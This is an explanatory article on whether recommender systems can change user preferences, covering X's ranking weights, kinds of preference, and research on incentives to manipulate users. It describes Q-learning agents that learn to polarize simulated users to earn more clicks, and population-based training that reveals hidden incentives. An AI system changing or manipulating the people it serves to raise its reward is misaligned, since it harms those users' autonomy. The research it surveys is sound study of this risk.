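# Recommender systems that change user preferences, and whether preferences can still be their target

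## What a feed optimizes, and what counts as a preference

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large stock to show a particular person, and ranks them. Social networks, video and music services, online shops and dating apps all use one. On a social network, it produces the feed, the ranked list of posts, videos and advertisements that a user scrolls through. Engineers build the system around a target, which is the quantity that the system maximizes or that its owner judges it by. The target is usually some measure of what users prefer, and the usual evidence of those preferences is engagement, meaning recorded clicks, watch time, likes and shares.

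A feed can also change what a person prefers. Someone who watches cooking videos every evening for a year may end up caring about cooking. If a feed selected those videos, it helped form the preference that the feed's owner now uses to measure its success. Whether a preference can still serve as a target in that case depends on what the feed maximizes and on which meaning of "preference" is used.

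### From candidates to a ranked list

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, describes four stages that most social media feeds share. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the millions of remaining items to roughly 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each of these, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so that one prolific author does not fill it.

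X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow these stages in a working system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version. That version gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts fit a model of the user's interests. Machine-learning models predict how the user will respond to each post. Filters drop posts that are too old, unsafe or already seen, and a last step mixes in advertisements. The audit also found thirteen places where the running system depended on something missing from the release. The missing pieces included the weights in the ranking formula, which X later published on 13 August 2026.

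The formula itself is short. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it, the score of a post is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a certain action on this post, such as liking or replying to it. Each w is the weight the platform gives that action. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, lists the main weights from the August release.

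| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not counts of other people's likes and reports, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Many readers concluded that it does, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this, Antipov reports. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a huge weight they would hardly affect the sum.

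Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a viewer will like post A, a 1% chance that they will reply and a 0.1% chance that they will tap "not interested". For post B, the chances are 4%, 3% and 0.25%. With the August weights, A scores 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.043 = 0.057, and B scores 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.108 = 0.062. The feed therefore ranks B first, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and more than twice as likely to tap "not interested" on it.

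X has since changed the weights. Mick's December 2026 thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. If the reply weight stays at 5, A now scores 0.065 and B 0.039, so their order flips even though nothing about the viewer has changed. Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes. A weighted sum is therefore already an interpretation of what the viewer wants. It also makes every action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate, so a large enough chance of likes can make up for any shortage of replies.

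Some of the predicted behaviour is barely voluntary, such as dwell time, the seconds a user lingers on a post. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 apparently did not include dwell time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the omission, because people linger over things they would never choose to share. The 2026 formula includes it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the new code, each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. After adding up the weighted predictions, X makes further adjustments, such as multiplying the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and marking down repeated posts by one author.

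Recommenders also differ in how far ahead they optimize. A myopic recommender picks each item only for its immediate payoff, even though the item may also affect what the viewer chooses later. X's weighted sum, taken by itself, is myopic because it scores each post by the likely response to that post.

A long-horizon recommender maximizes total payoff over many steps, so it may show an item that scores poorly now if that leads to higher scores later. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those that bring more reward over time. Such a system can increase its payoff by changing the viewer's preferences, and researchers have analysed this incentive formally.

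### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, and call this a revealed preference. The probabilities in X's formula forecast the behaviour that supposedly reveals it. A stated preference is one a person reports when asked, in a survey or a settings menu. A reflective preference is one a person holds and endorses after considering it.

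*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the idealized preference, which is what a person would want with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. It is more demanding than a reflective preference. Nobody can observe an idealized preference directly, but an interviewer could in principle record a reflective one, because it is a state the person is actually in.

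Suppose a feed shows Nadia a video of two drivers shouting at each other over a parking space. She watches it twice and reads the comments, from which a recommender would infer a revealed preference for more of the same. The next morning a survey asks whether she wants more videos like it, and she answers no, partly because no is the more respectable answer. A week later she thinks it over carefully and decides that ten minutes of other people's quarrels after work make her laugh and do her no harm, but that she wants none of them in bed at midnight. A recommender that followed her viewing behavior would show her many such videos, one that followed her survey answer would show none, and one that followed her considered view would show a few before eleven.

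Nadia's survey answer reflected her considered view no better than her viewing did. Franklin and colleagues note that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that a question's wording can sway their answers. Behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Brown imagines someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. The person may enjoy such videos, may think them a waste of time but find this one eye-catching, may be watching with contempt, or may have paused because a spouse was talking. The log records the same twelve seconds in each case. The difficulty is more than a lack of data. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, nobody can work out from behaviour both what an agent wants and how rationally the agent pursues it.

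Acts, answers and reflection overlap in practice. Tapping "not interested" is both an act and an answer to a question. Li and Gao classify replies as slower and more thoughtful than likes, which brings them closer to reflection, though an angry reply can also take effort without being thoughtful.

Platforms have nonetheless relied more on behaviour than on what users say they want. Franklin and colleagues write that the industry largely dropped systems built on users' ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. Judging ratings by how well they predict behaviour already favours revealed preferences. Several research groups now want a better balance between stated and revealed preferences. *Compass* (2026) starts from the gap between what people do and what they say when asked, and proposes aligning feeds through reflections that users make while scrolling. In *Understanding the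 Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for imagined people according to those people's stated values. The study concludes that ranking by stated preferences could complement ranking by engagement.

### Discovering a taste, changing a belief, changing a liking

So far, Nadia's preferences have been treated as fixed, and only the way of measuring them has varied. Over months, her preferences may change, or appear to. Suppose that in January she scrolls past every video about growing vegetables, and by June she watches most of them to the end. At least three explanations fit this record.

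She may have discovered a taste she already had. She grew up in a flat, had never seen a seedbed, and would have enjoyed the first good video at any time in her life. In that case the feed detected her taste and helped her notice it, but did not change it.

Or her beliefs may have changed because a video persuaded her that home-grown vegetables would halve her food bill. In June she still wants to save money, as she did in January, but she has a new view of how to do it. If the video's claim is false, her new interest is based on a mistake, and a correction might end it.

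In the third history, months of exposure made her fond of beans. She had no dormant interest in the subject and learned nothing relevant about it, and a feed full of pottery would have made her fond of pottery instead. Only this history is an induced preference shift in the strict sense, because the recommender changed what she wants.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish cognitive states, which describe how the world is, from conative states, such as desires and likings, which concern how it ought to be. The second history and the third differ in this way. Watch time isn't enough to tell the histories apart, because that requires answering counterfactual questions, such as whether she would have enjoyed the first video if she had given it a chance, and whether her interest would survive if she learned that the savings were imaginary.

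Real cases can combine discovery with changes in belief and desire. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix offered her more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". This looks like discovery. Brown also invents Hao, a married man who has long known that he is attracted to men. When his feed fills with LGBTQ+ content, he concludes that he behaves like a member of that community, and he forms a new desire to explore his bisexuality and present himself accordingly. His conclusion may be false, because the system might have picked the content based on the neighbourhood he lives in. Hao's case involves discovery, belief and desire, but a count of the items he opened would show only an increase.

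Franklin and colleagues argued that these questions need their own research field, which they called Preference Science. Their paper proposes a research programme and does not report an experiment. They define preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. They then outline how preferences are shaped by the environment in which people choose, their skills, and their own past behaviour. People act on their preferences, and they also come to like what they have been doing. Franklin and colleagues call for experiments and simulations that measure changes in preferences as well as behaviour, and for legal and ethical standards that separate acceptable preference change from manipulation. They also call for attention to second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences.

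### The argument against preference targets

The worry about feeds and preferences can be set out as an argument in four premises.

1. A preference target scores a feed by some preference of the user.
2. The feed changes those preferences.
3. So the score can rise because the preference changed and not because the feed served it better.
4. Nothing in the score separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

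Therefore no such score is sufficient as a target.

Numbers make the third premise easier to see. Say that Nadia at first rates documentaries 6 out of 10 and quarrel videos 4, and that her feed consists of documentaries. Its score is 6. The feed then switches to quarrels, and after half a year of them she rates quarrels 8 and documentaries 5. The score is now 8, a gain of 2. That gain has two parts:

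Change in score = (new feed by old ratings − old feed by old ratings) + (new feed by new ratings − new feed by old ratings)

= (4 − 6) + (8 − 4) = −2 + 4 = 2

The switch made her feed two points worse by her original ratings, but the change in her ratings added four points. A dashboard that tracks the score shows only the net gain of two points, which looks like better service. If her new ratings are the standard, quarrels beat documentaries by 8 to 5 and the switch was an improvement. The score is no basis for choosing between her old and new ratings as the standard.

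The fourth premise concerns the value of the change itself. If the feed had shown string quartets instead of quarrel videos, every figure could have been the same, including the rise from 6 to 8. Yet many people would be glad to have acquired a love of chamber music and sorry to have acquired a taste for watching strangers shout.

The argument does not require anyone to intend the change or the recommender to plan for it. The third premise is only that the score can rise in this way, which is possible under a myopic system as well as a long-horizon one. The conclusion is only that a preference score is not enough by itself. Such a score may still be useful alongside other criteria.

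The conclusion also goes further than the familiar complaint that clicks are poor evidence of what people want, which better evidence would resolve. A platform could replace the predicted like in the weighted sum with a predicted survey answer, or with a predicted verdict after a week's thought, and the formula would work as before. But the people who answer the survey or reflect for a week have already spent months with the feed. If the feed has changed what they say or endorse, the four premises apply to those scores just as they apply to clicks. They would apply even if Nadia's viewing, survey answers and considered judgment agreed about every video, because a feed that changed all three in the same way would create no disagreement between them.

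## The incentive to change users instead of serving them

A preference score can rise because the user's preferences changed, but that doesn't mean a given recommender will raise its score this way. Whether it does depends on whether changing the user would increase the score, and on whether the process that trains or selects the recommender can respond to that increase.

### When changing a viewer pays

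Suppose a viewer clicks on a documentary with probability 0.4 and on a prank clip with probability 0.3. Each prank clip the feed shows raises the probability for pranks by 0.05, up to 0.8, while the probability for documentaries stays at 0.4. A myopic system shows a documentary because 0.4 is higher than 0.3. That leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the system makes the same choice in every later slot and never shows a prank clip.

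A system that plans ahead compares whole sequences of recommendations. Showing only pranks gets 0.10 fewer expected clicks in the first slot and 0.05 fewer in the second. The two kinds of video get the same number of expected clicks in the third slot, and pranks get more from the fourth on.

| Slots | Expected clicks, all documentaries | Expected clicks, all pranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
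| 3 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 30 | 12.00 | 21.25 |

Over 30 slots, the first eleven pranks get an expected 6.05 clicks as the click probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and the remaining nineteen get 15.2, for a total of 21.25. If the viewer's tastes had not changed, 30 pranks would have gotten only 9 clicks, three fewer than the documentaries. The change in taste accounts for the other 12.25.

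Engineers often make later rewards count for less by using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a click once for each slot of delay. If this viewer kept watching indefinitely, the prank plan would score best for any discount factor above about 0.67.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell claimed that an algorithm built to maximize clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. Russell also claimed that this was already happening and that its consequences included the resurgence of fascism. In the later essay *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell makes the more general and more cautious claim that a machine built to satisfy human preferences may gradually mould them into ones that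 are easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does.

Predictable users help a system that maximizes clicks only if it can use its predictions to show them articles they are more likely to click. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the system no clicks. Suppose a moderate reader clicks on left-wing and right-wing articles alike with probability 0.5, while a partisan clicks on one side's articles with probability 0.9 and on the other's with probability 0.1. Averaged over both kinds of article, the two readers click equally often. But a feed that has learned the partisan's side can show only that side's articles and get an average of 0.9 clicks per slot, compared with 0.5 from the moderate. Russell's argument requires that real partisans resemble this one and that a feed can turn moderates into partisans without losing too many clicks in the process.

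Measuring satisfaction instead of clicks does not remove the incentive. Suppose the viewer rates every video out of 10, giving documentaries a 4 and pranks a 3 that rises by half a point per clip up to 8. After five slots, both plans have earned 20 points. After 30, documentaries have earned 120 and pranks 212.5. Every figure is ten times its equivalent in the click example, so the same plan wins at every length. If exposure moves ratings as it moves clicks, a platform that targets satisfaction instead of clicks has a better measure of how viewers feel about each video but the same reason to change those viewers, even if their ratings are sincere.

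### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) therefore distinguishes whether an incentive is present, revealed to the learner, or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

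In the prank example, the incentive exists in any run longer than five slots. Myopic training hides it from the system, while learning from whole sequences reveals it. Even a system that learns from whole sequences might not pursue the incentive, for instance because hardly anyone in its training data saw four pranks in a row.

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's data that the learner's own outputs cause. A feed can cause one by changing what its users click on, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They do not treat such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make collisions rarer, which changes its own data. They also distinguish removing a learner's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They do not want the second, because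 it would lead the learner to work against changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" uses "unit tests" to see which training methods reveal the incentive. These are environments so simple that a learner would be sure to pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two numbers drawn at random around zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers removes the random variation in the other at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now but lowers the next step's expected loss by the other number's entire variance. An ordinary learner adjusts only to its present loss, so its predictions stay near zero and it passes.

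The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. It runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The loss function and each learner's update rule stayed the same. Learners now often failed the test when populations were large and replacement was frequent. Those that happened to predict above 0.5 had smaller losses when the comparison came, so the procedure copied them. Selection among learners produced these failures without any single learner having to look ahead.

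Another test had an agent play a repeated game against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. An agent set to count only its current reward should never cooperate, and agents without the outer layer of selection almost never did. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience, led to cooperation most of the time in 10 of 30 runs without the outer layer, but only after the researchers had given the agent a contrived starting point. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves tended to coincide with the reward from earlier cooperation. Setting a planning horizon of one step therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

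Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices a point now, the later benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both unit tests, learners with context swapping behaved much like ordinary learners, except in a population of ten with replacement at every step, where they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

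It did not work in a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article, where a small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click on. The simulation was designed so that putting an article at the top always increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Interests therefore shifted under every recommender, and the experiment could only show whether a training method made them shift more.

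Population-based training made accuracy improve sooner and users' interests move faster and further. Among equally accurate learners, those with population-based training caused larger shifts than those without it when they predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, and smaller shifts below 60%. This pattern held only in settings where the make-up of the audience changed faster than individual interests did. Context swapping had no significant effect on these shifts. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to the task because the copies of the audience become so different that the best recommendation for one is wrong for another. A platform that rotated recommenders among groups of real users would face the same difficulty.

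### A path through the user's opinions

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what in a decision problem, to locate the incentive. Squares stand for decisions, circles for variables in the world and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing influences another. A dashed arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it makes that decision.

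A simple diagram of a feed has a square for each recommendation, a circle for the logged state (such as recent clicks) and a diamond for engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it leaves out the opinions and interests that the log does not capture. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appeared in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for these opinions and interests, with an arrow leading into it from earlier recommendations, since what people read can change what interests them.

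With that circle in place, a recommendation can affect reward by two routes:

- recommendation → logged response → reward
- recommendation → the user's later opinions → later response → later reward

Designers want the system to use the upper route. The lower route gives it what researchers who use these diagrams call an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions, meaning that its choices can change its reward by changing those opinions. The graph does not show which changes of opinion would raise the reward, or by how much. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" for a system if some change would raise its expected reward. This roughly matches what Krueger means by an incentive being present. Designers cannot easily remove the lower route because it runs through the log of users' responses, and without that log the system would have nothing to learn from.

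They say that a system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't change preferences. The comparison is useful, but it also covers systems that don't deliberately sacrifice clicks to change people. After ten pranks, the viewer in the earlier example clicks on pranks with probability 0.8. A myopic system that had learned from such histories would show an eleventh prank, while in the world without influence it would show a documentary. It therefore exploits user tampering under this definition, although it never gave up a click to change anyone.

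Their simulation does contain such an investment. A feed offers a user 30 posts in turn, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. There are five types of user, with these initial chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
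| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The researchers built in a polarizing effect. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor averaging more than 1, with the resulting chance capped at 0.75. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users, while the centrist's preferences don't change. The effect simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

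A Q-learning agent trained on these users learned a policy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it spends most of the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist posts and infers the user's type from the response. In the second quarter it shows mainly right-wing posts, although the user clicks on only about one in ten of them. In the second half it shows mainly left-wing posts, which the user now clicks on more often. For right-wing users, it does the same with left and right swapped. Centrists, whose preferences the agent cannot shift, get posts that fit their original tastes. The agent followed the same phases with simulated users it had not encountered in training.

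This can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. Seven such posts raise it from 0.40 to the 0.75 ceiling but lose 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 expected clicks. Every left-wing post after that gets 0.35 more expected clicks than before, so six of them make up the loss.

The agent gained little from polarizing users, however. A crude policy that recommended ten posts at random and then kept to whichever source had done best earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further reason for concern, because repeated training kept producing the polarizing policy even though a much less manipulative one did about as well. It also suggests that a designer could give up the tampering with little loss of reward, at least in this environment. The comparison is imperfect, since about three of the ten random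 posts come from the opposing side.

The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find a strategy of this kind when the environment contains one. It cannot show how strongly real posts change real opinions, because its designers chose the strength of that effect. Its simulated users also never get annoyed and leave. In a follow-up master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), Sparr let users quit and deliberately rewarded the agents for manipulation. Sparr explicitly does not claim that such tampering is happening now, or even that current systems are capable of it.

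### How far ahead deployed feeds look

Many feeds, including X's, still rank items by a largely myopic formula. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes it as common in the industry to predict how likely a user is to engage briefly with each item and show the one with the best chance. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at the Russian company VK report in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) that the models which gather candidate items usually train on myopic objectives too. They add that using reinforcement learning is little evidence that a recommender optimizes for the long term. OneRec, a deployed recommender, uses it to agree with another model's scores, not to maximize long-term reward. The VK researchers' own music recommender plans over a session, with a discount factor of 0.9, but they tested it only on recorded data.

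By 2019, YouTube had put a reinforcement-learning recommender into production and judged it by the time people spent watching, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's more recent ranking model, which estimates the long-term value of each ranking from rewards defined over a session.

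Live tests suggest why companies want such systems. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a policy trained on whole sessions with a greedy one-step policy in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The session-trained policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Gains were smaller in a test with a longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in late 2024. A model that estimated the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and an author raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

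A feed can also optimize for long-run payoffs without reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, credits a recommendation with what the user does later in the session, giving less weight to actions further from the recommendation. Pinterest now uses this method in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier Pinterest model designed to get users to come back to images they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the model raised clicks on revisited images by roughly 1%.

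Two of these targets come close to rewarding a change in the user. To choose its signals, the Pinterest team studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour that tended to come before a move to at least three active days a week. About 4% of them made that move. *Impatient Bandits* describes a model that was in production in several parts of a listening app. The model's creators expected recommendations to produce long-term satisfaction by forming recurring listening habits. A new habit is not necessarily a new preference. Someone who starts planning a kitchen will visit Pinterest more often whatever the feed does, and a listener may return every week to a podcast they would have loved at first hearing. But these systems look for recommendations that come before lasting changes in behaviour, and training cannot distinguish a taste the user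 discovered from one the system induced if both bring the user back.

A system can benefit only from changes in users that raise its reward within its horizon. If the reward covers a single session, the system can benefit from a recommendation that puts someone in the mood for ten more of the same. It gains nothing from a taste that takes six months to form, just as the prank plan has no advantage when the horizon is five slots.

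The way companies choose among recommenders can still lead to slower changes in users. At YouTube, according to Wang and colleagues, agents built on Google's Gemini language models now propose changes to the ranking model, including new definitions of its reward. One agent tests many candidates on recorded data. Another tests the best ones on live users and ranks them by business metrics that take days or weeks to come in. Human engineers used to do this work, and at most companies they presumably still do.

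Such a procedure shares the feature of population-based training that mattered in Krueger's unit tests. It keeps whichever version scores best after users have lived with it for a while, even if that version scores well because it changed them. Population-based training, however, copied the learners' parameters directly, thousands of times, while YouTube's agents alter a model's design and can run only a limited number of live experiments. Still, a myopic ranking formula does not make the whole system myopic, since a company that tunes the formula's weights on monthly retention is optimizing over months.

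### Whether any feed pursues the incentive

None of this shows that a deployed feed pursues the incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that long-horizon training creates direct incentives to manipulate users, and proposes penalties for preference shifts. It claims only that the incentives are present, and at most revealed. The live tests measured views, clicks, watch time and return visits, not what people wanted before and after. RecoMind's gain of nearly 16% in longer views could come from better matching, a better order of videos, a passing mood or a change in taste.

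A test would have to separate these explanations. In a forum discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one commenter proposed asking which recommender training would select if extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable. If training would select the same one, the effect on users' views does not explain the recommender's behaviour. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks straight away. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same comparison in their definition. A simulation can make this comparison by switching off the influence of videos on people, but a platform cannot. A platform could instead look for signs of an investment, meaning a run of items that the system predicts will do badly with a particular user, followed by a lasting rise in that user's response to something else. Ordinary exploration, in which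 a system shows unfamiliar items to test whether the user likes them, would leave a similar trace, so the platform would also have to check whether the pattern continued once the user's tastes were well known.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, is sceptical. When a commenter argued that companies spending billions to maximize time on their platforms were an obvious cause for concern, Shah replied that such armchair reasoning is a reason to consider the hypothesis but not to think it likely, and that the data Shah had seen did not favour it. A practical reason to expect a weak effect is that systems can easily learn to show people what they already like, because the reward is immediate. The reward for changing people comes later and is hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else in their lives.

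That reply is strongest against Russell's 2019 claim, which blamed the feeds of that time for political upheaval. It is weaker against the expectation that the incentive will matter more as recommenders optimize over longer periods. Platforms have since moved towards session-long and retention-based targets, and YouTube has automated part of the search for better ones. No one yet knows whether any of these systems gives up immediate clicks to change users' preferences for later gain. A measured change in users' tastes would not be enough to prove it, because tastes can also drift under a recommender that does not plan ahead.

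## How tastes can drift when the recommender plans nothing

In the prank example, the myopic system did not change the viewer's tastes, but only because it chose documentaries, which had no effect on them. Suppose instead that each documentary raises the viewer's probability of clicking on the next one by 0.05, starting at 0.4 and reaching a maximum of 0.8. The system still shows only documentaries, and after eight the viewer is twice as likely to click. It would have made the same choices if videos had no influence on people, so it does not even "exploit user tampering" in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense.

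Tastes can drift through a feedback loop in which the system shows an item, the user responds, and the system updates its estimate of what the user likes and shows more of the same. If exposure also strengthens the liking, each round makes the user more likely to see and respond to similar items in the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues named this effect in the title of their paper, *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021). *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that even a myopic recommender, which considers only the user's immediate response, can cause systematic and undesirable shifts.

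### Interest that runs to an extreme

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separate two halves of the loop that people often run together. They use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest, and "filter bubble" for the system's narrow selection of what to show. A user's interest in item a at time t is a number μₜ(a), positive if the user is keen on the item and negative if the user dislikes it. The distance between present and initial interests is

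‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

Interest is weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to pass every limit eventually, even if it later shrinks. It is strongly degenerate if the distance is certain to pass every limit eventually and stay above it. The term is mathematical and doesn't imply that the interest is bad, so a love of string quartets that grows without limit is also degenerate.

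Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above some threshold, and some chance of falling further when it is below that threshold. This condition is mild enough to cover a user whose interest nearly always returns to the middle, since over endless time even that user's interest will wander arbitrarily far. Strong degeneracy is the more telling result. It also requires that each step has a maximum size and that interest tends to rise when it is already high and fall when it is already low.

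To see what the recommender contributes, Jiang and colleagues ran a simulation in which the system showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user was more likely to click on an item the more it interested them. A click changed interest in the item by a small amount δ, which varied by item between −0.01 and 0.01, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Where δ is negative, clicking lowers interest and not clicking raises it, so interest tends back towards zero. The paper's conclusion that interest in every item runs to an extreme therefore follows only for items with positive δ.

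The recommenders differed mainly in how fast they changed the user's interests. One had perfect information about those interests and showed the five items that ranked highest. It did no planning, yet it caused faster drift than two standard learning algorithms that had to estimate the user's interests from clicks. Only a system that picked the items with the largest δ caused faster drift. Under these four, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Random recommendations also changed the user's interests, though much more slowly.

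Accuracy therefore tends to speed up drift, because an accurate system keeps showing the items whose appeal is already growing. However, adding slight noise to the perfectly informed system made interests move even faster. Without noise, the system stayed with the five items that happened to start on top. Slight noise made it occasionally try others, and it then kept showing those that drew a stronger response from the user. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift by spreading exposure over many items.

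The number of available items also matters. If it is finite and the feed runs forever, the system must show at least one item infinitely often, and if exposure reinforces interest in that item, the interest will degenerate. If the number of items grows in proportion to time, a system can limit how often anyone sees each one. In the simulation, this steady growth stopped the drift under random recommendation and both learning algorithms, though slower growth was enough for the algorithm that always tries unseen items first. The two systems with perfect knowledge kept driving interest to extremes at every rate of growth because they had no need to try new items.

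Jiang and colleagues recommend continual exploration and a growing pool of items. The second remedy is harder to apply when an "item" is a whole category, as it can be in their work. A video platform gains new clips every second but new subjects far less often, so adding a thousand quarrel videos would do nothing to limit someone's exposure to quarrels.

### A taste that turns towards what it is shown

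In that simulation, a growing interest in cooking leaves an interest in gardening untouched. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a model in which tastes affect each other. A list of numbers p describes the user, one number for each feature a video might have, and a similar list q describes each video. Both are vectors of length 1. The user's liking for a video is the product p·q, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete aversion. After the user watches video q, the preference changes in two steps:

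p̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η(pₜ·qₜ)qₜ

pₜ₊₁ = p̃ₜ₊₁ / ‖p̃ₜ₊₁‖

The first line moves the user towards a video they like and away from one they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel about it. The number η sets how impressionable the user is. The second line restores the length to 1.

Suppose Nadia's preference is 0.8 for cooking and 0.6 for gardening, and the feed has only pure cooking videos, (1, 0), and pure gardening videos, (0, 1). Let η be 0.5, which is unrealistically large but makes the movement visible. A myopic recommender shows cooking because 0.8 is more than 0.6. The update adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the cooking figure, giving (1.2, 0.6). Dividing by that vector's length, 1.342, gives (0.894, 0.447). A second cooking video changes this to (1.342, 0.447), and dividing by the new length, 1.414, gives (0.949, 0.316).

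| Cooking videos watched | Liking for cooking | Liking for gardening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.098 |

Each video divides the ratio of gardening to cooking by 1 + η, here 1.5. Dean and Morgenstern's proof gives the same result for any item shown again and again:

(pₜ·q)⁻² − 1 = (1 + η)⁻²ᵗ × ((p₀·q)⁻² − 1)

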